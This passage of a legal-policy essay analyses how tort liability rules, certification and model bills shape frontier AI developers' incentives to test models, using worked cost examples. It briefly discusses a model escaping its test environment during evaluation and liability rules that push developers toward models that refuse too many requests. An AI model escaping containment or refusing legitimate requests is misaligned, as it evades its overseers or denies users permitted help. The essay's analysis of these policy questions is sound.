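Judges who can't evaluate a model could still check whether the developer followed a proper process in assessing it, as US courts have long done in environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before it approves a major project with significant environmental effects. The statement has to describe those effects and consider alternatives. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court explained that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but allows an agency to approve a harmful project once it has adequately considered the harm.

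The Court limited judges further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after producing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court found the statement inadequate because it had not properly analysed the drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. It said judges should defer substantially to an agency's choices about a study's scope and level of detail. A flaw in the statement does not necessarily invalidate the approval, unless there is reason to believe the agency might have decided differently without the flaw.

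A court could treat an AI assessment similarly. It would check whether the developer had considered the relevant risks, tested for them by a recognised method, recorded the results and explained its decision, without deciding for itself whether the model was safe. Judges are good at this kind of review, and it would give developers a clear idea of what to do. The six-day evaluation would fail this review if the report never explained why the safeguards were on.

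The comparison fails in an important respect because courts in environmental cases review a public agency. Congress gave the agency the decision, and the agency normally publishes a draft for comment and earns no money from the railway. A frontier developer chooses its own tests, keeps most of the details secret and profits from an early release. If courts deferred to the developer, the party with the strongest interest in a short evaluation would decide its length. The remedy also differs, since a court that rejects an impact statement usually sends the agency back to improve it, while the patient has already been injured and needs compensation.

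A court that checks only the process can also end up rewarding paperwork. *Seven County* concerned a statement of thousands of pages, and a developer's lawyers could produce an equally long document about a weak evaluation. Company law has a comparable rule, under which courts seldom second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith. The comparison is imperfect, because shareholders chose to invest in the company, while the patient never agreed to let the developer take risks with her health.

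Negligence law judges conduct by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, which allows a compromise between strictness and deference. A court can be strict about steps that almost every competent evaluator would take, such as testing the model with its safeguards off, and about whether the developer acted on the results. It can be more lenient where competent evaluators disagree, as they might about how to score cheating. Deference makes more sense if someone other than the developer has checked the assessment.

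### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that specialists should make this judgment in advance. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

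Using a certifier would avoid several of the difficulties above. The certifier would review the evaluation before anybody was hurt, so hindsight would not affect its judgment. It could employ evaluators full-time, update its methods every few months and examine the model itself, whereas a jury hears from a few experts years later. A developer would also know before release whether its testing was sufficient.

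The patient would pay for this certainty. Suppose that a certifier had accepted the six-day evaluation. The attacker misused the model, so she could recover nothing from the developer, even with proof that the evaluation was careless, unless she could show something worse than ordinary carelessness. Weaker forms of protection would leave her with more:

| Legal effect of certification | What the patient can still do |
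|---|---|
| Immunity from misuse claims, as in Ball's proposal | Recover only if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
| Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Recover if she proves that the evaluation was careless despite the certificate |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Ask the jury to weigh the certificate against her own evidence |

The last row shows the usual rule for compliance with safety requirements. The American Law Institute says a defendant that has obeyed a statute may still have been negligent, because the statute may be only a minimum. Verification is therefore only evidence in a developer's favour, unless a legislature gives it more weight.

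In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed California's bills on private verification and auditor registration, SB 813 and AB 1405. Early drafts of SB 813, like Ball's plan, offered certified developers protection against suits over personal injury and property damage. Registration instead helps a court decide how much weight to give an audit, but it doesn't prove that the auditor tested a particular model well. In the hospital case, the patient's lawyers would want to know what the verifier examined, because a certificate based on the company's written policy is much weaker evidence about the February evaluation than one based on testing the model.

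The obvious objection to Ball's plan is that verifiers would compete by being lenient. Developers choose and pay them, and every developer wants its certificate quickly. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. There are so few frontier developers that losing one client could put a verifier out of business.

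Ball anticipated this and proposed that the commission license only bodies independent of the industry, audit them periodically, and revoke the licence of any that behaved negligently, for example by ignoring a developer's violations. The threat of revocation gives verifiers a reason to be diligent, but it may be less convincing once a verifier has certified several of the largest AI companies, since officials would hesitate to remove all those companies from the scheme at once.

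An experiment in India suggests a stronger safeguard. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then reduced their emissions.

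A legislature could do the same for AI by assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a common fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder than putting a second probe in a chimney, because a second team of evaluators may get a different result simply by being better at elicitation. The state would need its own skilled evaluators to tell a lenient verifier from an unlucky one, and it would be hiring from the same small group of people as developers, verifiers and plaintiffs.

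## Would stricter liability make developers test more, or less?

If developers had to pay for all the harm their models cause, they would have a strong reason to look for dangers before release. But victims can use a developer's test results against it in court, which gives developers a reason not to test. Strict liability leaves that reason in place, so the law also has to favor developers that tested over those that did not if testing is to be the cheaper choice.

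### The case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development with blasting or keeping a pet tiger. Courts already apply strict liability to both because they are uncommon and remain dangerous however careful people are. Weil thinks courts should treat the creation of powerful, poorly understood AI systems the same way. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) also supports strict liability, partly because AI developers admit they don't know what their technology can do.

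Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts usually look at how someone carried out an activity and ignore whether they should have done it at all. If a driver hits a pedestrian with a large SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Suppose the hospital developer had run all the usual evaluations and added all the usual safeguards, but the attacker had found a way round them. On Weil's view, the patient would probably lose, even if the company's engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

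The usual precautions may not be good enough. During the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic wanted developers to be liable for a catastrophe only if their safety plans had been inadequate. Weil objected that a company could follow the best available practice and still release a model that helped somebody shut down a city's power grid. It might be more responsible to withhold the model until safety methods improved. Strict liability would give the company a financial reason to do so, while leaving the decision to the people who know most about the model. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, presents this approach as an alternative to bans and safety regulations.

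Strict liability would also avoid many arguments about whether an assessment was good enough. A developer would run another week of tests if they were likely to save more in damages than they cost, and no jury would have to decide whether six days of testing had been enough.

### Two model bills

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that would put strict liability into state law. The institute published it in July 2026 with a companion, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which covers smaller harms but requires victims to prove more.

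| | Catastrophic harm bill | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms? | At least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Any harm that the state's products liability law covers |
| Who is liable? | Developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run and control a model capable of such harm | Developers above the same threshold or in control of a dangerous general-purpose model, along with distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm |
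| What must a victim prove? | That the model caused the harm | That the model was defective and that this caused the harm |
| Which defences fail? | That the developer was careful, or that the model acted on its own or unexpectedly | That the model acted on its own or unexpectedly; following regulations or industry practice is not enough by itself |
| Does testing matter? | No | Yes, in deciding whether the model was defective |

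The catastrophic harm bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives help with a biological weapon as an example, so the bill is evidently meant to cover misuse by criminals as well as accidents. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused with a modified copy. Companies that only use or resell the model would be exempt, and the developer could not use a contract to make them pay.

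The patient in the hospital case might not benefit. She is one person, and a six-day failure at one hospital network may not count as significant disruption of critical infrastructure. But the bill lets deaths and injuries add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so her claim could depend on how many other people those models had killed or injured that year. If she did qualify, her claim would not depend on the missed cyber evaluation.

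The evaluation would matter much more under the product liability bill. A court would have to consider whether the developer had tested the model before deployment with reasonable scope, rigour and independence. That includes looking for dangerous capabilities, giving testers enough time and access, and testing again after a significant upgrade. The developer would have to keep its records for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer (an "adverse inference").

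This inference could help the patient even if the developer never ran a cyber evaluation. The European directive's presumption about undisclosed evidence would not help her in that case, because the developer would have no records to disclose. The inference would help her show that the model was defective, but she would still have to prove that the defect caused her injury. The developer could escape liability by proving that another company altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Ramakrishnan notes that a bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would similarly let people sue AI developers under rules based on products liability.

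### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is a better basis for liability than strict liability. His main objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, even though the developer receives only part of the benefit.

Suppose a company expects to earn $8 million from releasing a model, and the release will cause $10 million of harm on average despite every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability the company would lose $2 million, so it would not release the model. If nobody else gains from the release, this is the right result, and the one Weil wants. But suppose the release would also bring $20 million of benefits to people who never pay the company, such as patients whose doctors learn something from it. Strict liability would then prevent a release that would leave society $18 million better off.

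Weil expects this to be less of a problem than it appears. If a model is worth its risks, customers should be willing to pay more for it, and development should continue at about the same pace. This argument applies only to the benefits customers receive. For benefits to everyone else, Ramakrishnan quotes Weil's separate reply that governments should subsidise the useful kinds of AI development with grants, tax credits and prizes.

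Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how developers design their models. If a developer must pay whenever somebody misuses its model's answer about the safe dose of a common medicine, it has a reason to make the model refuse the question, and it receives the subsidy either way. To correct this, the government would have to subsidise particular abilities in particular circumstances, which would take a great deal of expertise. Liability could also push companies to sell to businesses rather than to the public, because some members of the public are mentally ill and at greater risk of harm.

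The catastrophic harm bill avoids some of this by leaving smaller injuries to other laws. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could conceivably contribute to 100 deaths in a year through bad medical answers alone. Because the bill adds up separate deaths, the chatbot's developer might still have reason to make it refuse too many requests.

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules, arguing that a patchwork of state liability laws would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that a moratorium could leave a regulatory vacuum where states had begun to hold developers accountable. Both model bills concentrate on the most capable models, so most small companies would face little risk from them unless they distributed or deployed such a model, which could make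 them liable under the product liability bill.

### Dangerous and ordinary abilities

A legislature could try to limit strict liability to especially dangerous abilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that it could draw a workable line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous. A model that finds flaws in complex software is a less clear case, as is one that finds flaws only in simple software. These models differ in how much harm they are likely to do, which a court would consider in a negligence case anyway.

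The answer may also change over time. Once many models can find software flaws, releasing another such model might help the people who repair the flaws more than it helps attackers. A court applying negligence could weigh that benefit against the harm, but a court applying strict liability would hold the developer liable for the attacks without giving it credit for helping defenders.

The catastrophic harm bill reduces the problem by making the size of the harm its main threshold, because a court can count deaths more easily than it can classify a model's abilities. The court would still have to decide whether the model was capable of causing a catastrophe, but that would be clear if the model had just caused one.

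Existing law is another obstacle, because courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them. They have reasoned that selling a gun is not what makes it dangerous. Weil points out that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards that block some harmful uses while allowing legitimate ones. This is a good reason to treat the two industries differently, but it also suggests judging developers by whether they built reasonable safeguards, as negligence law does. A legislature could settle the matter by statute, as the model bill would.

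### Can a release be careless in itself?

Ramakrishnan also thinks Weil underestimates negligence. A court can find that a company was careless to release a product at all, without naming a precaution the company left out. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

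Weil argues the opposite in a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan discusses. Weil says some dangers come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, so a court could not identify any reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that jurors are unlikely to sympathise with a company that released a model it could not control, and that this defence would invite punitive damages. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried it. In *Raine*, for instance, OpenAI says it took reasonable precautions.

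The absence of such a case proves little, because courts have so far decided very few suits over frontier models. Ramakrishnan also acknowledges that judges sometimes dismiss claims that merely making a certain product was careless. Even if a judge allows the claim, the patient needs evidence that the risk of releasing the model outweighed the benefits. A developer that skipped its assessment has not produced that evidence, although an expert may be able to test the model later.

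Negligence has one clear advantage in encouraging tests. A company's lawyers can tell its managers that a thorough evaluation will help in court if something goes wrong. Under strict liability, the evaluation saves the company money only if it prevents harm. Ramakrishnan therefore expects lawyers and compliance staff to lose influence under strict liability, leaving more decisions to programmers and businesspeople, who may be less cautious.

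### Why a company might prefer not to know

A good evaluation can also hurt the company that paid for it. If testers find that a model can break into hospital networks, their report shows that the company knew about the danger and may help a victim prove causation. If the company releases the model anyway, a jury may decide that it consciously disregarded the risk and award punitive damages.

A company's own safety tests can become evidence against it in court, as happened to Ford in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). A boy suffered severe burns when another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind and the Pinto caught fire. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award. Without the crash tests, the boy's lawyers could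 still have argued that Ford should have known about the danger, but they would have had more trouble showing that it did know.

Ford could have avoided the punitive damages by improving the car, so the case shouldn't discourage testing by a company that intends to fix what it finds. AI developers face a harder problem because their safeguards rarely remove a danger completely. Even a careful developer may release a model with a known remaining risk, and its own report will describe that risk. The product liability bill adds to this exposure by calling for developers to document any decision to release a model despite identified risks. These documents are useful to victims, but the bill does not limit punitive damages for companies that keep them.

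Ramakrishnan notes that makers of cars and chemicals have similar incentives, but that regulators can require them to test their products and report dangers. He considers the rules for AI much weaker, and thinks it unwise to assume that AI companies are significantly more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products. The large AI developers publish the results of many evaluations, so fear of lawsuits has not stopped them from testing. But nobody knows which tests they would have run, or which results they would have published, without that fear.

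Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. The patient would no longer need the test report to prove carelessness, but she could still use it to seek punitive damages, and jurors who thought the company had behaved badly might award more for pain and suffering. Strict liability would also make any evidence connecting a model to an attack more costly to its developer. Suppose a developer can either keep a model on its own servers, where it can log what users do, or publish the weights. Publishing is riskier, but victims would find it harder to prove that an attacker had used this model. Negligence gives the developer a reason to hesitate, because a jury might find the publication itself careless, but strict liability removes that reason, as Ramakrishnan points out.

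### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hacking ability, and a $2 million test always finds it. Models without the ability cause no harm. Those with it have a 20% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and a $30 million fix cuts that chance to 5%.

If nobody tests the model, the average harm is:

0.1 × 0.2 × $500 million = $10 million

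If the developer tests the model and fixes any danger it finds, the average cost of the test, the fix and the remaining harm is:

$2 million + 0.1 × ($30 million + 0.05 × $500 million) = $7.5 million

Testing therefore saves $2.5 million on average, and a developer that bore all these costs would choose to test. Courts may give it different incentives. Suppose that half of the suits against untested developers fail, because victims cannot prove what a test would have found. Not testing then costs the developer only $5 million. Suppose also that victims always win against a developer that found the danger, and that the court awards triple damages because the developer knew about it. A harm of $500 million then costs the developer $1.5 billion, so the cost of testing becomes:

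$2 million + 0.1 × ($30 million + 0.05 × $1,500 million) = $12.5 million

A company that wanted only to save money would skip the test, although the test is worth doing.

Assuming triple damages is harsh, since a jury may well decide that a company that spent $30 million on a fix did not deserve punishment. With only an even chance of triple damages, testing would cost the developer $10 million. With no punitive damages, it would cost $7.5 million, still more than $5 million. Punitive damages make the problem worse, but in this example the weakness of suits against untested developers would be enough to cause it.

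### Which rules would make testing cheaper?

Lawmakers could make skipping the test more expensive, doing it less expensive, or both. The table shows how each change would affect the example.

| Legal rule | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $5 million | $12.5 million | Not testing |
| Certain liability for skipping | $10 million | $12.5 million | Not testing |
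| Certain and tripled liability for skipping | $30 million | $12.5 million | Testing |
| No punitive damages for developers that tested | $5 million | $7.5 million | Not testing |
| Certain liability for skipping, and no punitive damages for developers that tested | $10 million | $7.5 million | Testing |

A legislature could impose strict liability on developers that skip a required assessment, which would make them more likely to be held liable. Victims would still have to link their injury to the model, so some suits would fail. Even if every suit succeeded, strict liability alone would not be enough to make developers test, because a developer that tested could still owe triple damages.

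Tripling the damages for a missed assessment as well would make testing much cheaper than skipping it, but developers might then spend too much on tests. In the example, a test is worth doing only if it costs less than $4.5 million, but a developer facing tripled liability in both cases would pay up to $19.5 million for it. The developer might also decide not to release a useful model. This is less worrying if a legislature has already decided which tests are worth requiring, because a developer can do those tests and avoid the extra liability for skipping them.

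Making liability for skipping the test certain works better when developers that test are also protected from punitive damages. The developer's costs then match the real costs of $10 million and $7.5 million, so it would test only when the test was worth its price. It would still pay for the fix, which costs $30 million and avoids $75 million in expected damages.

However, the protection should cover only developers that tested and responded reasonably to the results. A developer that found a danger and released the model without addressing it should not escape punitive damages merely because it ran a test. Ramakrishnan warns against abolishing punitive damages altogether, because ordinary compensation can leave companies with too little reason to be careful. Limiting the protection in this way would reduce that problem, though courts would again have to decide what was reasonable.

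A civil penalty could also close the gap. With no other change, it would have to cost the developer more than $7.5 million on average, counting the cases the state never discovers. A single maximum penalty under SB 53, $1 million, would be far too small.

### Extra damages and personal liability

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider several penalties of this kind. One would apply to a developer that wrongfully injured somebody and had not employed competent, independent experts to periodically investigate that type of risk. The developer would owe the victim compensation, plus an additional sum that would go to either the victim or the government. Paying this sum to the victim would give people a stronger reason to sue, while paying it to the government would avoid giving one victim far more than she lost.

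The developer would owe these extra damages only if the victim won her suit. In the example, if half of the suits against untested developers still failed, doubling the damages would raise the cost of not testing to $10 million, less than the $12.5 million cost of testing. Tripling them would raise it to $15 million, more than the cost of testing. A legislature considering extra damages would therefore also have to account for how often victims could prove their cases.

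The penalty could also fall on individuals. If a developer without independent evaluators wrongfully caused a catastrophe, its officers and directors would have to compensate the victims personally. They decide whether to delay a release for an evaluation, and they may care more about their own money than the company's. But few executives could pay for more than a tiny part of a catastrophe, and a company might promise to reimburse them. The legislature would have to restrict such promises to preserve the deterrent. It would also need to define independence carefully, or executives could protect themselves by hiring the most lenient evaluators they could find.

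Another of Ramakrishnan's options would penalize a company for omitting a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, if the omission plausibly caused a catastrophe. The company would owe extra damages, or its officers could be personally liable. In an ordinary negligence case, a developer can point out that most of its competitors do equally little testing. Under this rule, a single more careful competitor would be enough to expose it to the penalty. Developers might respond by copying each other's best tests, but they might also be slower to tell each other about them.

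He would apply similar penalties to companies that fail to discover or disclose harm their models have already caused, which would discourage them from hiding incidents to avoid lawsuits. But he doubts that any change to liability rules could fully overcome the incentive to avoid damaging information. Weil acknowledges a different limit, which is that developers are likely to do too little safety research even if they expect to pay for the harm they cause, because the research benefits everyone, including their competitors. For example, a developer that invents a better evaluation method pays the whole cost, but other companies can use it too.

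### Shields for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use AI to serve their clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documents about its model and explain the model's known limitations to the professionals who use it. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

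The patient in the hospital case would be unaffected, because the attacker was not a professional using the model for a client. The reasoning for professional users is that a doctor who knows a model's weaknesses can check its answers, so the law can expect more of the doctor and less of the developer. That reasoning does not apply to strangers, who cannot protect themselves by reading a developer's documents.

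A shield that depends only on disclosure can also lead developers to test without making their systems safer. Suppose the developer in the worked example owed nothing if it ran the test and published the result. It would spend $2 million on the test, but spending $30 million on the fix would not reduce its liability. The average harm would stay at $10 million, and the total cost would be $12 million, which is worse than not testing. Publishing the result might still help if it drove customers away or allowed hospitals to prepare. To make the fix more likely, lawmakers would have to protect only developers that acted on their results.

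Congress has created a narrower protection for records about dangerous roads. It wanted states to identify these roads so that the federal government could help pay to improve them, but state officials feared that accident victims would use the lists in court. Congress therefore barred victims from using material that officials had compiled for the funding program. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) but explained that it did not protect information officials had collected for other reasons.

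A similar rule for AI would let developers test without creating evidence against themselves, but it would deprive victims of the evidence they most need. The rule alone might not be enough to get developers to test. If, in the example, half of the suits against developers that tested now failed as well, and courts awarded no punitive damages, testing would still cost a developer $6.25 million, compared with $5 million for skipping it. A narrower rule that barred test results only as grounds for punitive damages would take less away from victims, who could still use the results to prove carelessness and causation.

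### Harm caused by testing

A test can harm people outside the company, as the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed. The danger is greatest when evaluators have switched off a model's safeguards and given it hacking tools. If the model then escapes the test environment, it has fewer restrictions than the version customers would use.

This cost can change whether a test is worth doing. Suppose the $2 million test in the example also had a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm to outsiders. That would add $1 million to its average cost and raise the total cost with testing from $7.5 million to $8.5 million, which is still less than the $10 million cost of doing nothing. With a 3% chance of the same harm, the total would be $10.5 million, and the developer would need to find a safer way to run the test for it to be worth doing.

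A developer that has to pay for injuries caused during testing has a reason to isolate its test systems and watch them closely. Legal protection for testing should therefore cover what the results reveal, but leave the developer liable for damage done during the test. The catastrophic harm bill covers development and training, so it would impose strict liability even for a model that escaped before release, but only if the damage reached the bill's thresholds. For a smaller incident, a victim would probably have to prove that the company was careless in containing the model.

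## Can damages deter harms larger than a developer can pay for?

The worked example above assumed that the developer could pay any court award up to $1.5 billion. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could cause trillions of dollars in losses, more than any developer could pay. A court could still award the full amount, but a company can't lose more than it has, so the part of the award it can't pay gives it no additional reason to be careful.

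### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant that cannot pay damages in full is judgment-proof. Shavell analysed how this affects behaviour in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs other people $100,000 like one that costs them $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way.

In Shavell's model, a company decides how much care to take, and more care makes an accident less likely. Society is best off when the company chooses the level of care that gives the lowest total of:

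cost of care + (probability of an accident × harm)

Under strict liability, the company will instead look for the lowest total of:

cost of care + (probability of an accident × harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

If a company can pay for all the harm it causes, the damages it pays can equal that harm. If it can't, it may take too little care, and with very few assets it will take none. It may also start projects that it shouldn't. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

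Shavell found that negligence encourages care better than strict liability does. Under strict liability, taking care only lowers the chance that a company will have to pay, whereas under negligence a company that meets the legal standard owes nothing, so a little more care can remove its whole liability. But a company with few enough assets will ignore the standard because it has so little to lose.

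### A $200 billion harm

Ramakrishnan gives an example that fits this model. A developer with $5 billion in assets has an AI system with a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. For each regime, the table adds the cost of the regime to the expected cost of the remaining harm.

| Safety regime | Remaining risk | Total for a developer with $5 billion | Total for society |
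|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, which costs it the least, at $60 million. Society would be best off with the comprehensive regime. If the comprehensive regime included the required assessment, the developer would save money by skipping it.

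A developer with more than $200 billion could pay for all the harm from the catastrophe, so its total costs would match society's. It would choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability, and also under negligence if courts required that regime.

Ramakrishnan's figures show that negligence gives the developer with $5 billion enough incentive to adopt the advanced regime if courts require it, but not the comprehensive one. He says that the incentive is significant for either regime, depending on how closely courts' idea of reasonable care follows the reductions in risk. The most the developer can save by satisfying a court is the $50 million of expected liability that it faces under the basic regime. The advanced regime costs $50 million, which is $40 million more than the basic one, so the developer complies if courts require it. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million, or $190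 million more than the basic one, so the possible saving gives the developer some incentive to comply, but far too little.

The need to prove causation could weaken even the first result. The advanced regime halves the risk from 1% to 0.5%, so half of the catastrophes that happen under the basic regime would have happened under the advanced one too. If victims had to show that the missing precautions were more likely than not to blame, they would fail, because the probability is only 50%. A developer that expected this could stop at the basic regime and pay victims nothing. Relaxing the proof of causation for careless defendants would restore the developer's incentive to adopt the advanced regime.

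The same figures show how many assets a developer would need before it chose each regime:

| Developer's assets | Choice under strict liability | Choice under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | None | None |
| $1 billion to $8 billion | Basic | Basic |
| $8 billion to $30 billion | Advanced | Advanced |
| $30 billion to $37.5 billion | Advanced | Comprehensive |
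| Over $37.5 billion | Comprehensive | Comprehensive |

In this example, a developer therefore needs only $37.5 billion, rather than $200 billion, to have the right incentive under strict liability, because the comprehensive regime removes so much risk relative to its cost. A negligence rule lowers the requirement to $30 billion, which helps only developers with between $30 billion and $37.5 billion, a fairly narrow range.

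Economists also disagree about whether negligence has this advantage in general. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that if care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence. This is partly because a company that has spent money on safety has less left to pay victims. With Ramakrishnan's figures, accounting for this spending changes each of the developer's totals by less than $1 million, so the ranking stays the same. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, dispute the usual view that insolvency is less of a problem under negligence.

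The figures also illustrate Weil's complaint that, under negligence, courts can overlook whether a model should be released at all. If courts require only the advanced regime, a developer that adopts it pays $50 million, and the public still bears an average of $1 billion in harm. The developer would profit from releasing a model that earned $60 million, unless a court found the release itself careless.

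### Valuations and ability to pay

The largest developers are valued at far more than $37.5 billion, but those valuations may overstate what they could pay after a catastrophe. Alphabet and Meta are worth much more than $200 billion on the stock market, and private investors have valued OpenAI and Anthropic above that figure too. These valuations reflect what investors expect the companies to earn, and a catastrophe would change those expectations. Customers would leave, regulators might force the model off the market, and few investors would buy new shares to help pay for damages.

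A developer that investors value at $300 billion might sell for $60 billion after a catastrophe. If it had borrowed $35 billion against its data centres, the lenders would generally be paid from the sale of those data centres before any victim. That would leave $25 billion for victims who had lost $200 billion, or 12.5 cents for each dollar lost.

The valuation better predicts how careful the developer will be. Its shareholders would lose nearly all of the $300 billion, even though most of that value would disappear rather than go to victims. Moving from the basic regime to the comprehensive one would reduce the chance of that loss from 1% to 0.1%. This would save shareholders $2.7 billion on average and cost only $190 million, so they would want the comprehensive regime even if nobody could sue. However, this assumes that the company would lose that much value even without lawsuits. If customers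 came back after a few months, the shareholders' main risk would be what the courts could take.

Some possible harms would cost more than any developer is worth. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, but the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, since either catastrophe would bankrupt it.

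Under negligence, damages might deter harms larger than a developer can pay for. If a developer has $500 billion in assets, a 1% chance of ruinous liability costs it $5 billion on average. If a more dangerous release would earn $1 billion more than a safer one, and a jury would excuse the developer for choosing the safer one, it gives up $1 billion in profit to avoid $5 billion in expected liability. With $50 billion in assets, it would avoid only $500 million in expected liability, so it would choose the more dangerous release. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that real companies may not calculate this carefully, but thinks sophisticated businesses will respond to such large stakes.

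### Evidence from other industries

Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof by moving dangerous work into a separate company with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins studied this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (1990), looking at trades where workers may fall ill many years after exposure to a hazard. A large company that hands the hazardous stage of production to a small one can shield its own assets from the workers' claims. By the time the workers sue, the small company may have little money or have closed.

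Ringleb and Wiggins tested the idea with a regression on small firms that entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors. This fits their explanation, but large companies also contract work out to save money. Counting new firms does not show whether the work became more dangerous or whether injured workers went uncompensated.

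*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) offers more direct evidence about safety. A parent company does not normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts. But before 1998, some US appeals courts made parents pay to clean up their subsidiaries' toxic sites if they controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. The Supreme Court rejected those tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), holding that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself.

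The ruling changed the law only in regions whose courts had been strict with parents. Akey and Appel compared plants in those regions with plants in regions where the law had already favoured parents, using data on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. Over the next five years, the affected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also did 15–17% less of the work that prevents pollution during production, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment did not change significantly, so the plants apparently polluted more because they were less careful.

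The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay, as Shavell's model predicts. Harm could also realistically exceed a company's assets, which is the model's other condition. The worst sites cost an average of $43 million each to clean up, but the government's claims against three companies ranged from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of its claims.

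Evidence on chemical spills is more mixed. In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, Alberini and Austin found that small firms caused a disproportionate number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine in US states with strict liability, but they found no such effect for halogenated solvents. Akey and Appel report that other work by Alberini and Austin associates strict liability with fewer environmental accidents.

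These studies suggest that AI companies would spend less on safety if the law let them leave the cost of any harm with a subsidiary, but they provide little evidence of how much less. Pollution is routine and managers know its costs, whereas no AI developer has yet had to pay for a catastrophe. Akey and Appel measured pounds of waste rather than injuries, and they caution that their setting does not let them rigorously calculate the effect on society as a whole.

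A frontier developer would also find it harder to move its most dangerous work to a small company, since training a leading model takes a lot of money and computing power. But it could transfer the finished model to a subsidiary that owned little else and rented its computers from the parent. If that subsidiary skipped the cyber evaluation, the patient in the hospital case could recover damages from the parent only by showing that the parent was itself careless or by persuading the court to disregard the separation between the companies.

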